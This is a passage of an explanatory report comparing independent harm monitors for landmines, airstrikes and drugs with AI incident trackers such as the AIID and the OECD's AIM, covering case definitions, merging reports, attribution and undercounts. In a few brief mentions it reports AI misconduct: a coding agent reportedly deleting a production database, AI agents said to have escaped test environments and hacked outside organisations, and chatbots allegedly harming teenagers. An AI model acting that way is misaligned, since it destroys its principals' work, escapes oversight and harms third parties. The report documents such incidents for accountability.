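# Independent Monitoring of Landmine, Airstrike and Drug Harm: Lessons for Tracking AI Incidents

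## What harm monitors do and who runs them

Harm monitoring is the systematic collection of cases in which a weapon, product or technology has hurt people. Its oldest and largest branch is drug safety. Since the 1960s, doctors, patients and manufacturers have reported suspected drug reactions to national authorities, which pool the reports internationally. Campaigners began a worldwide count of landmine casualties in the late 1990s, and in 2014 a journalist and a data scientist started one for civilians hurt in airstrikes. Databases of harm involving artificial intelligence (AI) are newer, and the best known dates from late 2018. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, its founder, Sean McGregor (2026), describes cases as varied as a camera system that mistook the writing on a pedestrian's shirt for a licence plate, a companion chatbot that allegedly influenced a teenager toward suicide,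 and face-swapping software that got fraudsters past financial identity checks.

An organisation that does this work on landmines, airstrikes or drugs is usually called a monitor, while a database that does it for AI is called a tracker.

### From reports to a published figure

Harm monitors work from reports, each of which is a single source or submission that describes a case, such as a newspaper article, a neighbour's Facebook post or a form that a doctor fills in. An incident is the case itself, either one harmful event or one bounded series of events. Whatever the subject, monitors take six steps to turn reports into a list of incidents that others can cite.

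A monitor first has to define a case. Landmine Monitor, the main count of mine casualties, includes anyone killed or injured by a device that was set off by the presence, proximity or contact of a person or vehicle. That covers unexploded shells lying in a field but not shells that explode on landing. The definition affects the count. Nigeria declared 577 mine casualties for 2025, while the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Global Casualty Data for 2025* (2026) gives 296. A United Nations dashboard with the same total of 577 attributes a third of the incidents behind it to airstrikes and artillery fire, which the Monitor does not count. That probably explains only part of the gap, since the two figures also rest on different sources and the Monitor describes its own as a conservative minimum. The threshold for reporting drug harm is low. In *"Artificial Intelligence" for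 Pharmacovigilance* (2022), Ball and Dal Pan, two officials of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), write that a company must submit a report when there is an identifiable reporter, an identifiable patient, an adverse reaction and a suspect product, whether or not anyone believes the drug caused the reaction.

Monitors must next find reports of harm. Landmine Monitor and Airwars, which tracks airstrikes, rely mostly on open sources, meaning material that anyone can obtain, such as news, social media posts and official statements. Drug regulators rely mostly on what others send them, much of it spontaneous reports, which are unsolicited accounts of suspected reactions from doctors, patients and others. AI trackers depend heavily on the press. The AI Incident Database's *Initial Collection Methodology* says readers should treat the collection as representative only of "public incidents",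 those notorious enough for the popular or research press to cover.

Several reports often describe the same event, so the monitor has to merge them. An Airwars researcher starts with one claim of harm at a specific date and place, searches for every other source that refers to it, and files them all under a single event code, according to Airwars' *Source Library Explanatory Note* (2026). Ten posts about one strike therefore count as one incident, which keeps publicity from inflating the count.

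The fourth and hardest step is attribution, which means judging what caused a harm and who was responsible. Which of the two is in doubt depends on the kind of harm. When a bomb destroys a house, the cause of the deaths is clear, but several air forces may have been flying that night, so Airwars records how likely it is that the named party was responsible. Airwars (2019) described 80 civilian deaths from the campaign against Islamic State that officials had admitted and attributed to some country other than the United States, but for which no country had accepted responsibility. With drugs, the product is known, but it may not have caused the harm, because sick people take medicines and some would have got worse anyway. The Saudi regulator, SFDA (2026), warns alongside its quarterly figures that a report of an adverse event does not by itself prove that the drug caused it. Regulators look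 for a signal, a pattern in the reports suggesting that a drug may cause a reaction, which somebody then has to test.

After publishing, the monitor corrects its figures, sometimes by a large amount. Landmine Monitor first published a total of 8,605 casualties for 2016, and a year later the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor had raised it to 9,437 as late information came in. Its preliminary figure for Myanmar in 2025, taken from a single source, was 745. The full edition, five months later, gave 1,891.

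### Counts, rates and missing cases

A count is the number of cases on the list. A rate is that number divided by exposure, or how much opportunity for harm there was, measured for example in people treated, miles driven or conversations held. The undercount is the number of cases that occurred but are not on the list.

Suppose a regulator has reports of liver injury for two drugs, and all the reports are correct. A million people take Drug A, which is old, and ten thousand take Drug B, which is new.

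| | Drug A | Drug B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People treated (exposure) | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Recorded cases (count) | 200 | 20 |
| Recorded cases per 10,000 people | 2 | 20 |
| Share of cases that anyone records | 1 in 20 | 1 in 2 |
| Actual cases | 4,000 | 40 |
| Actual cases per 10,000 people | 40 | 40 |

The two drugs are equally dangerous, but A looks ten times worse by count and B looks ten times worse by recorded rate. The recorded rates differ only because doctors have stopped reporting problems with the old drug and are alert to the new one. A monitor rarely knows the figure in the fourth row. Most have only the second, and some can obtain the first.

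Harm monitors acknowledge that their counts are incomplete. The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) states that many casualties go unrecorded each year, and that some countries, especially those at war, have no working system for recording them. A monitor's count can also be higher or lower than the official one. According to Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026), the US military reviewed its 2025 strikes in Yemen and accepted 80 civilian deaths at the port of Ras Isa, where Airwars had found at least 84. For a strike in Sanaa, it accepted five, where Airwars had initially found three or four.

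### Landmine Monitor and Airwars

Six non-governmental organisations, including Human Rights Watch and Handicap International, founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines (ICBL) in October 1992, after seeing what mines did in the places where they worked. The campaign secured a treaty in December 1997 and won that year's Nobel Peace Prize. In June 1998 it created Landmine Monitor to check whether governments were complying with the treaty. The ICBL describes the Monitor as the treaty's de facto monitoring regime, but not a formal inspection regime. Its researchers gather public information and make some field visits, but stay out of war zones.

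The Monitor belongs to the campaign, which merged with a sister coalition against cluster munitions in 2011. A committee drawn mainly from five non-governmental organisations oversees its output. Much of its money comes from governments, including Australia, Norway, Germany and the Holy See. The United States, which never joined the treaty, funds the research on casualties and clearance but not on ban policy. The Monitor publishes country profiles and an annual global survey, whose casualty records from 1999 to 2024 cover 165,724 people. The latest edition came out on 24 November 2026. It recorded at least 6,929 people killed or injured in 2025, the most since 2020, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). ABC News' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports that about 84 per cent of them were civilians and that 162 countries are now bound by the treaty.

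Airwars has a more journalistic origin. Chris Woods had run a project on drone strikes at the Bureau of Investigative Journalism in London. In August 2014, as a US-led coalition began bombing Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, he started Airwars, and that November he and Basile Simon registered the name. Airwars said early on that the project was needed because, with so many nations bombing, it was hard to determine who was responsible when civilians died, and because the armed forces needed to be more open.

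Airwars is a British not-for-profit company with a Dutch subsidiary and an affiliation to Goldsmiths, University of London. A director runs it from day to day under a volunteer board. Emily Tripp has led it since 2022, according to CIPS, a policy centre at the University of Ottawa. Foundations and private donors provide most of the money. As of 2019 Airwars declined support from governments taking part in the conflicts it monitors. This rule is stricter than Landmine Monitor's, though most of the governments that fund the Monitor have signed up to the ban it checks. Airwars' main product is a public archive, in which its *Casualty Recording* counts 12,550 incidents and 77,340 recorded deaths across 12 conflicts. These are documented allegations, and the strength of the evidence varies between entries. Airwars' *Your support matters* (2026) reports that it has added Farsi and Spanish speakers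 to its rapid-response teams this year. In November it published an investigation of early AI in American targeting in Somalia, Shabibi's *Maven's dawn* (2026), which found no evidence that the technology had reduced civilian harm.

### The drug databases and their outside critics

Outsiders built the landmine and airstrike counts because no official body was publishing adequate ones. For drugs, public authorities hold the main databases and the law requires manufacturers to contribute, so independent groups mostly critique the official data collection.

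The World Health Organization (WHO) started its Programme for International Drug Monitoring in 1968, a few years after the sedative thalidomide had caused thousands of severe birth defects. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre's *Being a member of the WHO Programme for International Drug Monitoring* explains that the health ministry or another national authority in each member country sets up a centre to collect and forward reports. These go into VigiBase, the global database, which held over 40 million reports at the end of 2024, according to its published profile, *VigiBase*. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, in Sweden, has run the programme since 1978 under an agreement between the Swedish government and the WHO. It describes itself as an independent, self-funded, non-profit foundation, and it serves over 180 countries and regions. It is independent in a different sense from Airwars, because its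 data come through governments. The programme still has official backing, and in May 2026 the World Health Assembly, which governs the WHO, passed a resolution on strengthening this work.

Regulators also keep their own databases. The European Union's is EudraVigilance (European Medicines Agency, *2025 Annual Report on EudraVigilance*). The American one was long called FAERS. According to Ball and Dal Pan (2022), it received nearly two million reports a year from industry and several hundred thousand directly from the public. The mix varies by country. In the first quarter of 2026, the Saudi regulator received 27,553 reports from health professionals and 1,765 from companies. According to the technology vendor IntuitionLabs (2026), the FDA launched a single platform, the Adverse Event Monitoring System, on 11 March 2026 and moved FAERS into it. The seven older databases it is replacing handled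 roughly 6 million reports a year for about $37 million, or some six dollars a report.

Three of the outside critics have long records. Public Citizen, the American consumer group that Ralph Nader founded in 1971, has a health research arm that petitions the FDA to restrict or withdraw drugs. The Institute for Safe Medication Practices, a US non-profit dating from 1994, grew out of pharmacists' work on medication errors and has published its own analyses of the FDA's data. *Prescrire*, a French journal for doctors and pharmacists published since 1981, is funded by subscriptions and carries no drug advertising. Because the authorities have already gathered millions of reports, these groups can concentrate on reinterpreting the data and arguing about what should be done.

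### The AI trackers

McGregor took the idea for the AI Incident Database (AIID) from aviation and nuclear power, which record their failures to learn from them. He thought companies using AI kept repeating one another's mistakes because they had no shared record of them. He began work in late 2018 with help from the Partnership on AI, a coalition of technology companies and civil-society groups, and later moved the project to the Responsible AI Collaborative, a non-profit founded for the purpose. Human editors maintain the database, which was active as of June 2026. McGregor meant it to be one of many, with companies and governments contributing their own records, but he now concedes that this has not happened as he hoped. The European Union's AI Act and a California law now require some reporting to authorities, but only of the most serious or safety-critical cases.

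Charlie Pownall, a communications adviser, started AIAAIC in 2019 as an independent public repository. It covers more than the AIID, including controversies as well as incidents, and algorithms and automation as well as AI.

The third tracker, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM), belongs to the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, which launched it in 2023. Software picks out news reports of incidents and of hazards, which are events that could have led to harm. AIM's ownership resembles that of the drug databases, but it relies on press coverage, like the AIID, and no company or doctor has a duty to report to it.

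### Four views and four disputes

These arrangements suggest four different answers to how AI harm should be tracked:

- Editors should build a public record out of news reports, which are available now and need nobody's permission.
- Independent researchers should document each case in enough depth to withstand a denial from the party they name.
- Companies, professionals and users should report to a central body, as they do for drugs, because they see harm that never reaches the press.
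- Somebody should measure rates of harm, because a list of cases without exposure cannot show whether a system is getting safer.

A person can hold more than one of these, but money and skilled staff are short, and each view has a cost that its supporters tend to play down. Four questions divide them, and the older monitors have a record on all four:

- Can outsiders establish what caused a harm and who was responsible for it?
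- How many cases go unrecorded, and do the missing ones differ from those on the list?
- Does cooperation with governments and companies bring in better information, or mainly cost the monitor its independence?
- Has monitoring changed what governments and companies do?

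## The case for a public record built from news reports

The AIID's editors work from public sources: newspaper coverage of AI failures, court filings, regulators' recall notices and some companies' own accounts. This lets a small group build a record now, without a new law or anyone's permission. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, name the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures programme as one inspiration. That programme gives each publicly known software flaw a permanent number so that everyone can refer to the same thing, and the AIID numbers AI failures and abuses in the same way. A developer planning a new product can search the database for past failures of systems with the same goal or method.

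The editors also count breadth as a strength. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists incidents from the 109 records that the AIID added between February and April 2026. A navigation system reportedly routed a double-decker bus to a low bridge in Washington state, injuring seven people. A facial recognition error reportedly put a Tennessee woman in jail for months, and a coding agent reportedly deleted a company's production database. No single regulator covers all of these. The AIID also keeps the text of its sources. Editors remove advertisements and menus but may not paraphrase or tidy the story, so a reader who doubts an editor's summary can check it against the source.

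Paeth and colleagues acknowledge that companies know more about their own systems than any newspaper does, but add that this knowledge is also incomplete, because customers adapt models in ways the maker cannot see, and logs may be partial or lost. Even a compulsory reporting scheme would therefore have gaps. Companies also volunteer little information. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) matched 1,901 incidents to company filings with the US securities regulator and found that companies had reported fewer than 2 per cent of them.

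### How the AIID admits a case

The working rules are in the second version of the editors' guide, dated 1 October 2026. In it Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, give editors five questions to ask of any submission:

1. Did a specific event, or a traceable series of events, take place?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even without knowing the exact model?
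3. Did the system help to bring about the harm?
4. Did somebody suffer harm, or come credibly close to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

The AIID can also include material that doesn't describe an event, such as a paper demonstrating a theoretical attack. It calls these entries "issues", which are roughly what the OECD calls hazards.

For the third question, the editor applies a but-for test, considering whether the same harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system's action, output or omission. If a company's AI programme leaks employee data because somebody set ordinary access controls wrongly, the editor leaves the case out, since the leak would have happened anyway. The system need not be the only cause, or even the main one. It need not have malfunctioned either, so the record includes cases where fraudsters used image generators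 that worked as their makers intended. Scams using synthetic media made up the largest group of new records between February and April 2026, 22 of the 109.

An event must meet a fairly low threshold of harm to count as an incident. Invented case citations meet it when a lawyer files them with a court, but they remain a product error if someone catches them in a private draft. A chatbot outage that annoys thousands of users does not qualify unless it leads to something worse, such as an interruption to emergency care.

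The AIID also includes near misses, which it calls "near harm", if something outside the system prevented the harm. For example, it counts a case where a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, but usually not one where the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down, because the safeguard worked.

After accepting a case, the editor has to decide whether it is new. *Automating AI Failure Tracking* (Russo, Orlando and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a record that shows why this takes care. A machine in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. According to one headline, 54 workers were treated and one was in a critical condition. According to another, 24 were sent to hospital. The AIID files both articles as reports under one incident, whose description gives the figure of 24 in hospital. Reports of a lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry a year later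 would go into the same record. The paper's data had 815 incidents and 3,805 reports, or nearly five reports per incident, and an editor had linked every one by hand.

A separate event can be a "variant" of a known incident if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harms. If nobody knows which system was involved in one of the two events, or if the mechanism differs, Atherton and McGregor prefer to link them more loosely, as "related" incidents.

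### Sources and wording

Editors build each record on a baseline source, the one that best establishes what happened. Atherton and McGregor's guide ranks primary public documents first, such as court filings, recall notices and official investigations. Independent journalism with clear sourcing comes next, then specialist or local outlets with facts found nowhere else, then first-hand social media posts when there is no other direct evidence. If two sources are equally good, editors use the earliest one that is free to read. The guide also warns that official documents can be authoritative on what an institution did but biased in its favor on whether it was to blame, so the best records combine them with reporting by outsiders.

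Editors match their wording to the evidence, using "allegedly", "reportedly" or "purportedly" for claims that nobody has established and stating admissions and court findings directly. If a case settles without an admission, they still describe the wrongdoing as alleged. They may not use writing style or market share to guess which company made an unnamed chatbot. If later reporting undermines the claim that AI was involved, they revise the record or remove it from the collection.

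The AIID records publicly documented allegations and does not judge each one. Only this rule lets a few people run a worldwide record, because adding "allegedly" to a title takes a moment, while a court can take years to find out whether a chatbot contributed to a death. But the rule makes totals harder to interpret, since each record counts equally even when the evidence is very different. One of the spring's additions concerns a California teenager who reportedly died of an overdose after seeking drug advice, allegedly from ChatGPT. Another concerns an article that the technology site Ars Technica itself retracted over quotations that AI had apparently made up.

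### AIM's automated pipeline

AIM applies the same idea using software instead of editors. It gets its articles from Event Registry, a commercial service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day and groups articles about the same happening into clusters called "events". AIM takes only the events tagged with an AI-related concept, such as machine learning, facial recognition or self-driving cars. That leaves about 1,000 a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, whose 2025 text describes the steps that follow.

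Language models sort the events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. The first round uses only Event Registry's summary of each event. A small model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one, GPT-4o, reclassifies the rest. In the second round, the same two models classify the full text of the individual articles, and the event takes the label that most of its articles received. For example, an event first labelled an incident becomes a hazard if two of its three articles are classified as hazards. If no article qualifies, AIM drops the event.

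A third model, o3-mini, then writes the title and summary and fills in details such as the country, the type of harm and the people affected. It works from three articles by different outlets, which the software selects by each outlet's ranking in its own country. The model does this once, when the event enters the database, so the summary would not reflect later corrections to the articles.

The last step is a check for repeats. Software converts the summary of each new event into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then finds the ten existing entries with the closest numbers. The o3-mini model checks whether any of the ten describes the same thing. If none does, AIM creates a new entry.

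The pipeline runs every day and gathers articles on an event for four days. The OECD chose that period to catch the peak of press coverage, and it warns that articles published later are likely to enter AIM as a separate event. This is a serious weakness for a record of harm, because lawsuits, recall notices and investigators' findings usually appear weeks or months after the event. AIM therefore stops gathering articles before most of the documents that the AIID ranks highest exist.

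On 4 December 2026 the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* carried two new entries about the same fall in the price of Bitcoin to below $50,000, headed "AI and Quantum Computing Fears Trigger Bitcoin Market Crash" and "AI-Driven Cryptography Fears Trigger Bitcoin Sell-Off". A third new entry covered the European Commission's preparations to investigate OpenAI and Anthropic over AI agents that had escaped test environments and hacked outside organisations. Under the AIID's rules, an investigation is a response and belongs with the incident that prompted it.

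The OECD's description of AIM lists three classes, but the rules have changed since it was written. Each live entry includes a machine-written reason for its label, and by December 2026 those reasons referred to two more classes, "Complementary Information" for updates and responses to earlier events and "Beneficial Use". The entries do not name the models that produced them, so it is unclear whether GPT-4o and the others are still in use. The class for updates should catch some follow-up stories, though it missed the European investigation. AIM also used older machine-learning methods until November 2024, and the OECD has been reclassifying the entries from that period. A rise or fall in AIM's totals can therefore come from a change of method.

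AIM also applies the term "hazard" broadly. Of the first 17 entries on the site on 5 December 2026, 11 were hazards. Three of those were warnings from the head of the British intelligence service MI6, Bill Gates and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The AIID's editors would normally leave out forecasts of this kind.

### One attempted fraud in both trackers

A small case from the same day shows how the two methods differ. In Miaoli, Taiwan, a scammer courted an 81-year-old man with fake photographs and asked him for money for a funeral. Bank staff and police recognised the images as AI-generated and stepped in before he lost anything. AIM has an entry for the case. The right-hand column below shows the AIID's guide applied to the same facts.

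| | AIM's entry | A record under the AIID's rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Class | Incident | Incident, as a near miss |
| Date | 5 December 2026 | The day the scammer first used the images on the man, if a source gives it |
| People affected | "General public" | A class such as elderly scam victims, without his name |
| Who was responsible | Not given | Scammers, as users of the system; no named developer |
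| AI origin of the images | The title states it as fact | "Reportedly", since it rests on the judgement of bank staff and police |
| An arrest a month later | Probably a new entry | A further report on the same record |

Both trackers classify the case as an incident, but AIM's classification contradicts its own definition, which requires actual harm. AIM's stated reason describes the harm as "narrowly averted". The AIID's definition includes near misses, and Atherton and McGregor give a nearly identical case as an example, in which a bank employee stops a transfer in a voice-cloning scam.

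It is less clear whether this incident meets the but-for test. Romance scammers succeeded for years with stolen photographs of real people, and this one might have done just as well without AI. An AIID editor would have to decide whether the generated images made a difference, and two editors might disagree. The output of AIM's model described the image as "central to the fraudulent activity" but did not address what would have happened without it.

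### AIAAIC and the MIT tracker

AIAAIC, like the AIID, takes submissions from the public, but it covers more kinds of technology and more kinds of event. According to *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026), it counts any sudden disruption or crisis that comes to public notice and "causes or potentially causes harm". The AIID requires at least a near miss.

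The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses language models to classify the incidents in the AIID's reports by severity of harm, risk level under the EU's AI Act, cause, and type of risk (seven broad categories and 24 narrower ones). It collects no incidents of its own, but it fills a gap because the AIID hosts several classification schemes and, according to Sidhu and colleagues, its editors have applied none of them to the whole database.

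The reliability of the machine's labels is uncertain. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a trial in which two experts classified ten incidents independently, then agreed on a shared set of labels. The researchers compared eight language models with that set. The experts' initial labels often differed, and their agreement score on severity was 0.31, where 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce. On the AI Act's risk levels, four of the eight models did worse than chance. After the researchers rewrote the instructions for that scheme, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the experts' level of agreement on all five schemes. But they had refined the instructions on the same ten incidents used for the test, and they plan a larger trial with some cases held back. In June 2026 the tracker was still running on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.

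People classifying AIID records had already met the same problem. Paeth and colleagues describe how researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology repeatedly rewrote their definitions and examples to get annotators to agree. Disagreement fell but never went away, partly because people from different backgrounds see harm differently.

### How large the trackers are

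In April 2026 the AIID held 1,460 incidents, while AIM held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026). AIM's combined total rose from about 18,434 in mid-October, as shown on the OECD site, to about 19,660 by 5 December, or roughly 25 entries a day. At that rate, AIM adds as many entries in five days as the AIID added between February and April.

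Cleaning the data removes much of AIM's lead. In September 2026, Allmendinger and colleagues pooled all three public trackers. They used language models to remove AIM entries in which no harm had occurred or AI had played no part, then merged records of the same event, looking for matches up to 45 days apart rather than four. This left 9,001 incidents since 2016. The AIID and AIAAIC together accounted for 2,872, and AIM added 6,129 that neither of them had. Five months earlier, AIM had listed 9,218 incidents, excluding hazards. Duplicates explain only part of the drop, since the researchers also counted every incident that AIM shared with the hand-edited trackers among the 2,872. Some duplicates probably remain, because the researchers kept records apart when in doubt, reasoning that a missed merge leaves a duplicate but a wrong one "erases an incident".

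AIM's speed and breadth are still useful. Even after this cleaning, it supplied two incidents for every one the human editors had found. It is the better source for early notice of a new kind of fraud in a country with little English-language press, though the AIID is better for citing a case.

### Six hundred workplace incidents, or 57

Ledford (2025), in *Does artificial intelligence harm labour?*, examined what an American policymaker could learn from both trackers about AI's effects on workers. AIM has a field for the people affected, so Ledford selected "workers", the United States and the 19 months up to 1 August 2024, and got 600 incidents with 6,744 news reports. The AIID had no such field, so Ledford downloaded all 721 incidents then in the database and searched them for seven terms, including "hiring", "firing" and "workplace". The search returned 126 incidents, and Ledford kept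 57 after reading them.

The AIID set was the smaller by a factor of ten even though it came from every year and every country that the database covered. Several things contributed to the gap:

- AIM was already much the larger tracker, and it was still using its older machine-learning method.
- AIM had marked 35 per cent of its 600 incidents as future threats, while Ledford admitted only harm that had already happened. Taking those out leaves about 390, still nearly seven times as many.
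- AIM's "workers" tag covered engineers under pressure to build AI as well as people whose jobs AI was changing.
- Ledford left out several kinds of AIID case by hand, including hiring and firing at AI companies, algorithms that administer unemployment benefits, and most deepfakes.
- The search terms were hit and miss. All six incidents that "scheduling" found were about work, but only 11 of the 33 that "compensation" found were.

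Nobody knows how much each of these factors contributed, but none of them is evidence that the AIID's editors overlooked 543 workplace harms. Changing the definition of harm to workers changes the total by hundreds. Press coverage also affects the counts. AIM's worker incidents clustered in arts and entertainment, which fits the heavy coverage of the Hollywood strikes, and Ledford warns that heavy coverage is a poor guide to how many workers in an industry AI harms. Ledford concludes that the trackers' descriptions of risks to workers were not detailed and reliable enough to support policy.

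That is a fair judgment of the trackers as statistics. It weakens the editors' own case less, because that case rests on the value of individual records. A warehouse safety officer looking for past robot accidents needs a dozen good examples, not a total. But a database with no field for workers makes those examples harder to find.

### Harms that do not fit in one record

Some harms are hard to divide into incidents, even for a careful editor. Paeth and colleagues drew this lesson from their first 750 or so cases, and their hardest example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Dutch authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly based on the output of a discriminatory algorithm. Many children went into foster care, and the government eventually resigned. It is unclear when the algorithm became part of the process or when the harm ended. The AIID has one record for the whole affair,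 though each family could reasonably have had its own.

Popular products cause the opposite problem. A chatbot with millions of users can make the same kind of mistake thousands of times, and no newspaper will write thousands of articles about it. The AIID tried to log such repeats with little effort by recording them as variants. Car crashes do get reported, but the reports often lack the technical detail to tell one crash from another, and investigators group a dozen or more together.

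Other harms have no identifiable victim. The AIID includes an incident in which YouTube's recommendations reportedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted the result. No particular viewer was clearly harmed, and any damage was to public life. The editors include such cases but admit they are perhaps the hardest to analyse or compare.

### What the editors warn against

Atherton and McGregor caution in their guide that the AIID is not a neutral record of all AI harm and should not be used to calculate rates. They also advise against comparing the safety of companies or products by their incident counts without a defensible measure of exposure. The database is likely to overrepresent wealthy countries, well-known companies, spectacular events and English-language stories, and to miss harm inside private organisations or in routine office work. A lack of records for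 a country or an industry is not evidence that it has had no incidents.

Where the editors look also affects what the database holds. In the spring of 2026 Atherton searched news and fact-checking sites in south-eastern Europe for cases the AIID had missed. Of the 22 synthetic-media scams added in those three months, at least nine came from Albania, Kosovo, Croatia and Bulgaria, and most of these dated from 2023 or 2024. A plot of new records by country would show an apparent surge of fraud in the Balkans that came from a few months of one editor's searching. The search also shows how much an English-language record had been leaving out.

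The OECD is similarly frank about AIM's dependence on the press. It does not verify the articles, and its site calls AIM a "media discourse monitor". The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) sorts the data into 14 themes and presents the results as shifts in press attention. Readers can partly judge the AI Incident Database's own dependence on the press from its *Apps and Summaries* page, which links to charts of which outlets supply its reports and how long the press took to report each incident.

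Atherton and McGregor also urge caution about company totals. A high total may mean only that a company sells many products or that editors have applied its tag generously. A product name may refer to a very different model in 2026 than it did in 2022. Totals can also change without any new incidents, because editors sometimes merge two database entries that turn out to be the same company. Atherton and McGregor therefore ask researchers who use these totals to record the date they took the data.

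## The case for independent researchers who document each case

The AIID and AIM start from what journalists have published. Airwars and Landmine Monitor also use press reports, but their researchers look for harm themselves through neighbourhood Facebook pages, aid groups and mine-clearance teams, often in the language of the people who suffered it. Airwars names the dead where it can and archives the military's statements so that readers can compare the two. Supporters of this approach want somebody to do the same for AI, and in 2026 civil-society groups asked governments and funders to pay for it.

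Part of the argument is about remembering the victims rather than about statistics. *Counting Every Casualty Worldwide*, from the United States Institute of Peace (USIP), quotes a casualty recorder who observed that countries at war display pictures of their soldiers, with names. Of the civilians, the recorder said, "Their names disappear and their bodies disappear, their memories disappear."

Names also have a practical use, because an army can dismiss a casualty total as propaganda more easily than a list of one family's members, with photographs, at a house that anybody can find on a satellite map. Airwars, in its *Methodology*, defends its policy of publishing names and pictures partly by citing belligerents' repeated denials of responsibility.

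### The Standards for Casualty Recording

People in this field call their work casualty recording. Every Casualty Worldwide's *Standards for Casualty Recording* (2016) defines it as a systematic and continuous attempt to document direct violent deaths, incident by incident or person by person. This excludes indirect deaths, such as those from starvation during a siege. Airwars and Landmine Monitor record injuries as well as deaths.

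The Standards grew out of a meeting of recorders in London in 2011. According to Every Casualty Counts' *Ten years of the Standards for Casualty Recording*, those recorders wanted to know whether projects working in different conflicts, under different laws and on different budgets, could produce records that courts and governments would trust. Drafting took four years, with help from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the International Criminal Court and Human Rights Watch, among others. The 58 final standards cover how a recorder explains itself to the public, its methods, its definitions, security, and publication. They are based on five principles: do no harm, transparency, inclusiveness, consistency and responsibility. The drafters wanted a framework that recorders could adapt, and nobody can force a government or an armed group to follow it.

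A usable record needs at minimum a place, a date, the kind of source and the number killed, according to Every Casualty Counts' *What data should casualty recorders collect?* The place can be anything from a town to GPS coordinates, and recorders add the victims' names, ages and sex if they can learn them. When the Standards came out, their drafters wrote on the ICRC's blog that recorders in the middle of a war will often lack such details but can still gather useful data (ICRC (2016)). They gave the examples of Iraq Body Count, which records civilian deaths in Iraq, and the Israeli group B'Tselem. The UN human rights office (OHCHR) later published its *Guidance on Casualty Recording*, which aims to increase the number of reliable sources and harmonise their practices.

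*Practitioner Conformance with the Standards for Casualty Recording* (Brealey, 2020) examined whether four organisations follow the Standards: Airwars, Nigeria Watch, the Guatemalan forensic group FAFG, and Crisis Tracker, whose staff in the Democratic Republic of Congo hear of attacks over a high-frequency radio network. Airwars now describes its method as having been judged "highly conformant". The study has some value because few organisations that collect cases of harm let an outsider examine their working practices. But Brealey worked for Every Casualty Worldwide, which had produced the Standards, and Airwars belongs to that organisation's network of recorders, so the study was closer to a review by colleagues than to an audit.

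No equivalent exists for the AI trackers. The AIID's guide and the OECD's method for AIM each apply only to their own database.

### How Landmine Monitor finds its cases

Landmine Monitor works far from most of the explosions it counts. For the 2025 edition, it had a little over a dozen researchers covering more than 30 countries, with help from members of the International Campaign to Ban Landmines, according to the campaign. The network seems to have been larger once, since Handicap International put it at about forty researchers in an older interview. Some of the researchers are mine survivors, who share advice about the work in Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Through the Lens of Survivor Researchers*. Six editors covered casualties, contaminated land, safety education and help for victims, and they recorded casualties in 51 countries.

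The Monitor's rule that a person or vehicle must have set off the device is hard to apply from a news story. A bomb buried in a road may go off because a car drives over it or because someone detonates it remotely, and the wreck can look the same either way. If the researchers know or reasonably suspect remote detonation, they leave the casualties out. For 2018 they excluded 427 casualties in Yemen because the evidence did not clearly show that the victims had triggered the explosions (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Landmine Monitor 2019*, 2019). They excluded hundreds more in Libya, Pakistan, Syria and other countries.

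The rule has also changed over time. For some years the Monitor left out fighters who blew themselves up while laying improvised mines, because the devices were probably meant to be detonated remotely. It began to include them again in 2018, when the evidence increasingly pointed to mines with sensitive triggers. Landmine Monitor (2009) describes a stricter test for Iraq and India, where reports were particularly hard to verify. In those countries, an improvised device counted only if a hand or foot had set it off. The Monitor discloses these changes in footnotes, so readers who skip them can end up comparing totals counted under slightly different rules.

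The figures themselves come from several kinds of source, which the Monitor combines country by country:

- national mine-action centres, the government offices that coordinate clearance, and the annual declarations that governments make under the treaty;
- UN agencies and other international organisations;
- charities and other operators that clear mines;
- hospitals and local non-governmental organisations, where they keep usable records;
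- media reports, both from the Monitor's own searches and through the Armed Conflict Location and Event Data project (ACLED), which compiles news of political violence worldwide.

Afghanistan's 2018 casualty count shows why one source is rarely enough. The national mine-action authority had recorded 1,435 casualties, but the official record covered soldiers poorly because the Afghan army had stopped publishing its losses in May 2017. The Monitor's analysts found 799 more casualties, most of them military, in ACLED's compilation of news, which brought the country's total to 2,234.

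The best evidence for the independent approach comes from 2008, when the Monitor recorded 5,197 casualties in 75 countries and areas. In the 28 that had no formal system for recording mine casualties, the Monitor found 1,408 casualties, mainly through media reports. The other 47 had a system, but in 28 of them the Monitor found another 955 casualties that the system had missed, through the media, hospitals and non-governmental organisations. Together, these two groups made up about 45 per cent of the casualties recorded that year. Official systems supplied the majority, and the shares will have changed since then.

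Much of what the Monitor added came from the press, so it does not contrast sharply with a news-based tracker like the AIID. But the Monitor's researchers start with a country and ask what happened there, and they read the newspapers alongside an official list, which can help them find what the newspapers left out. AIID editors usually don't have such a list.

### A year at the Monitor

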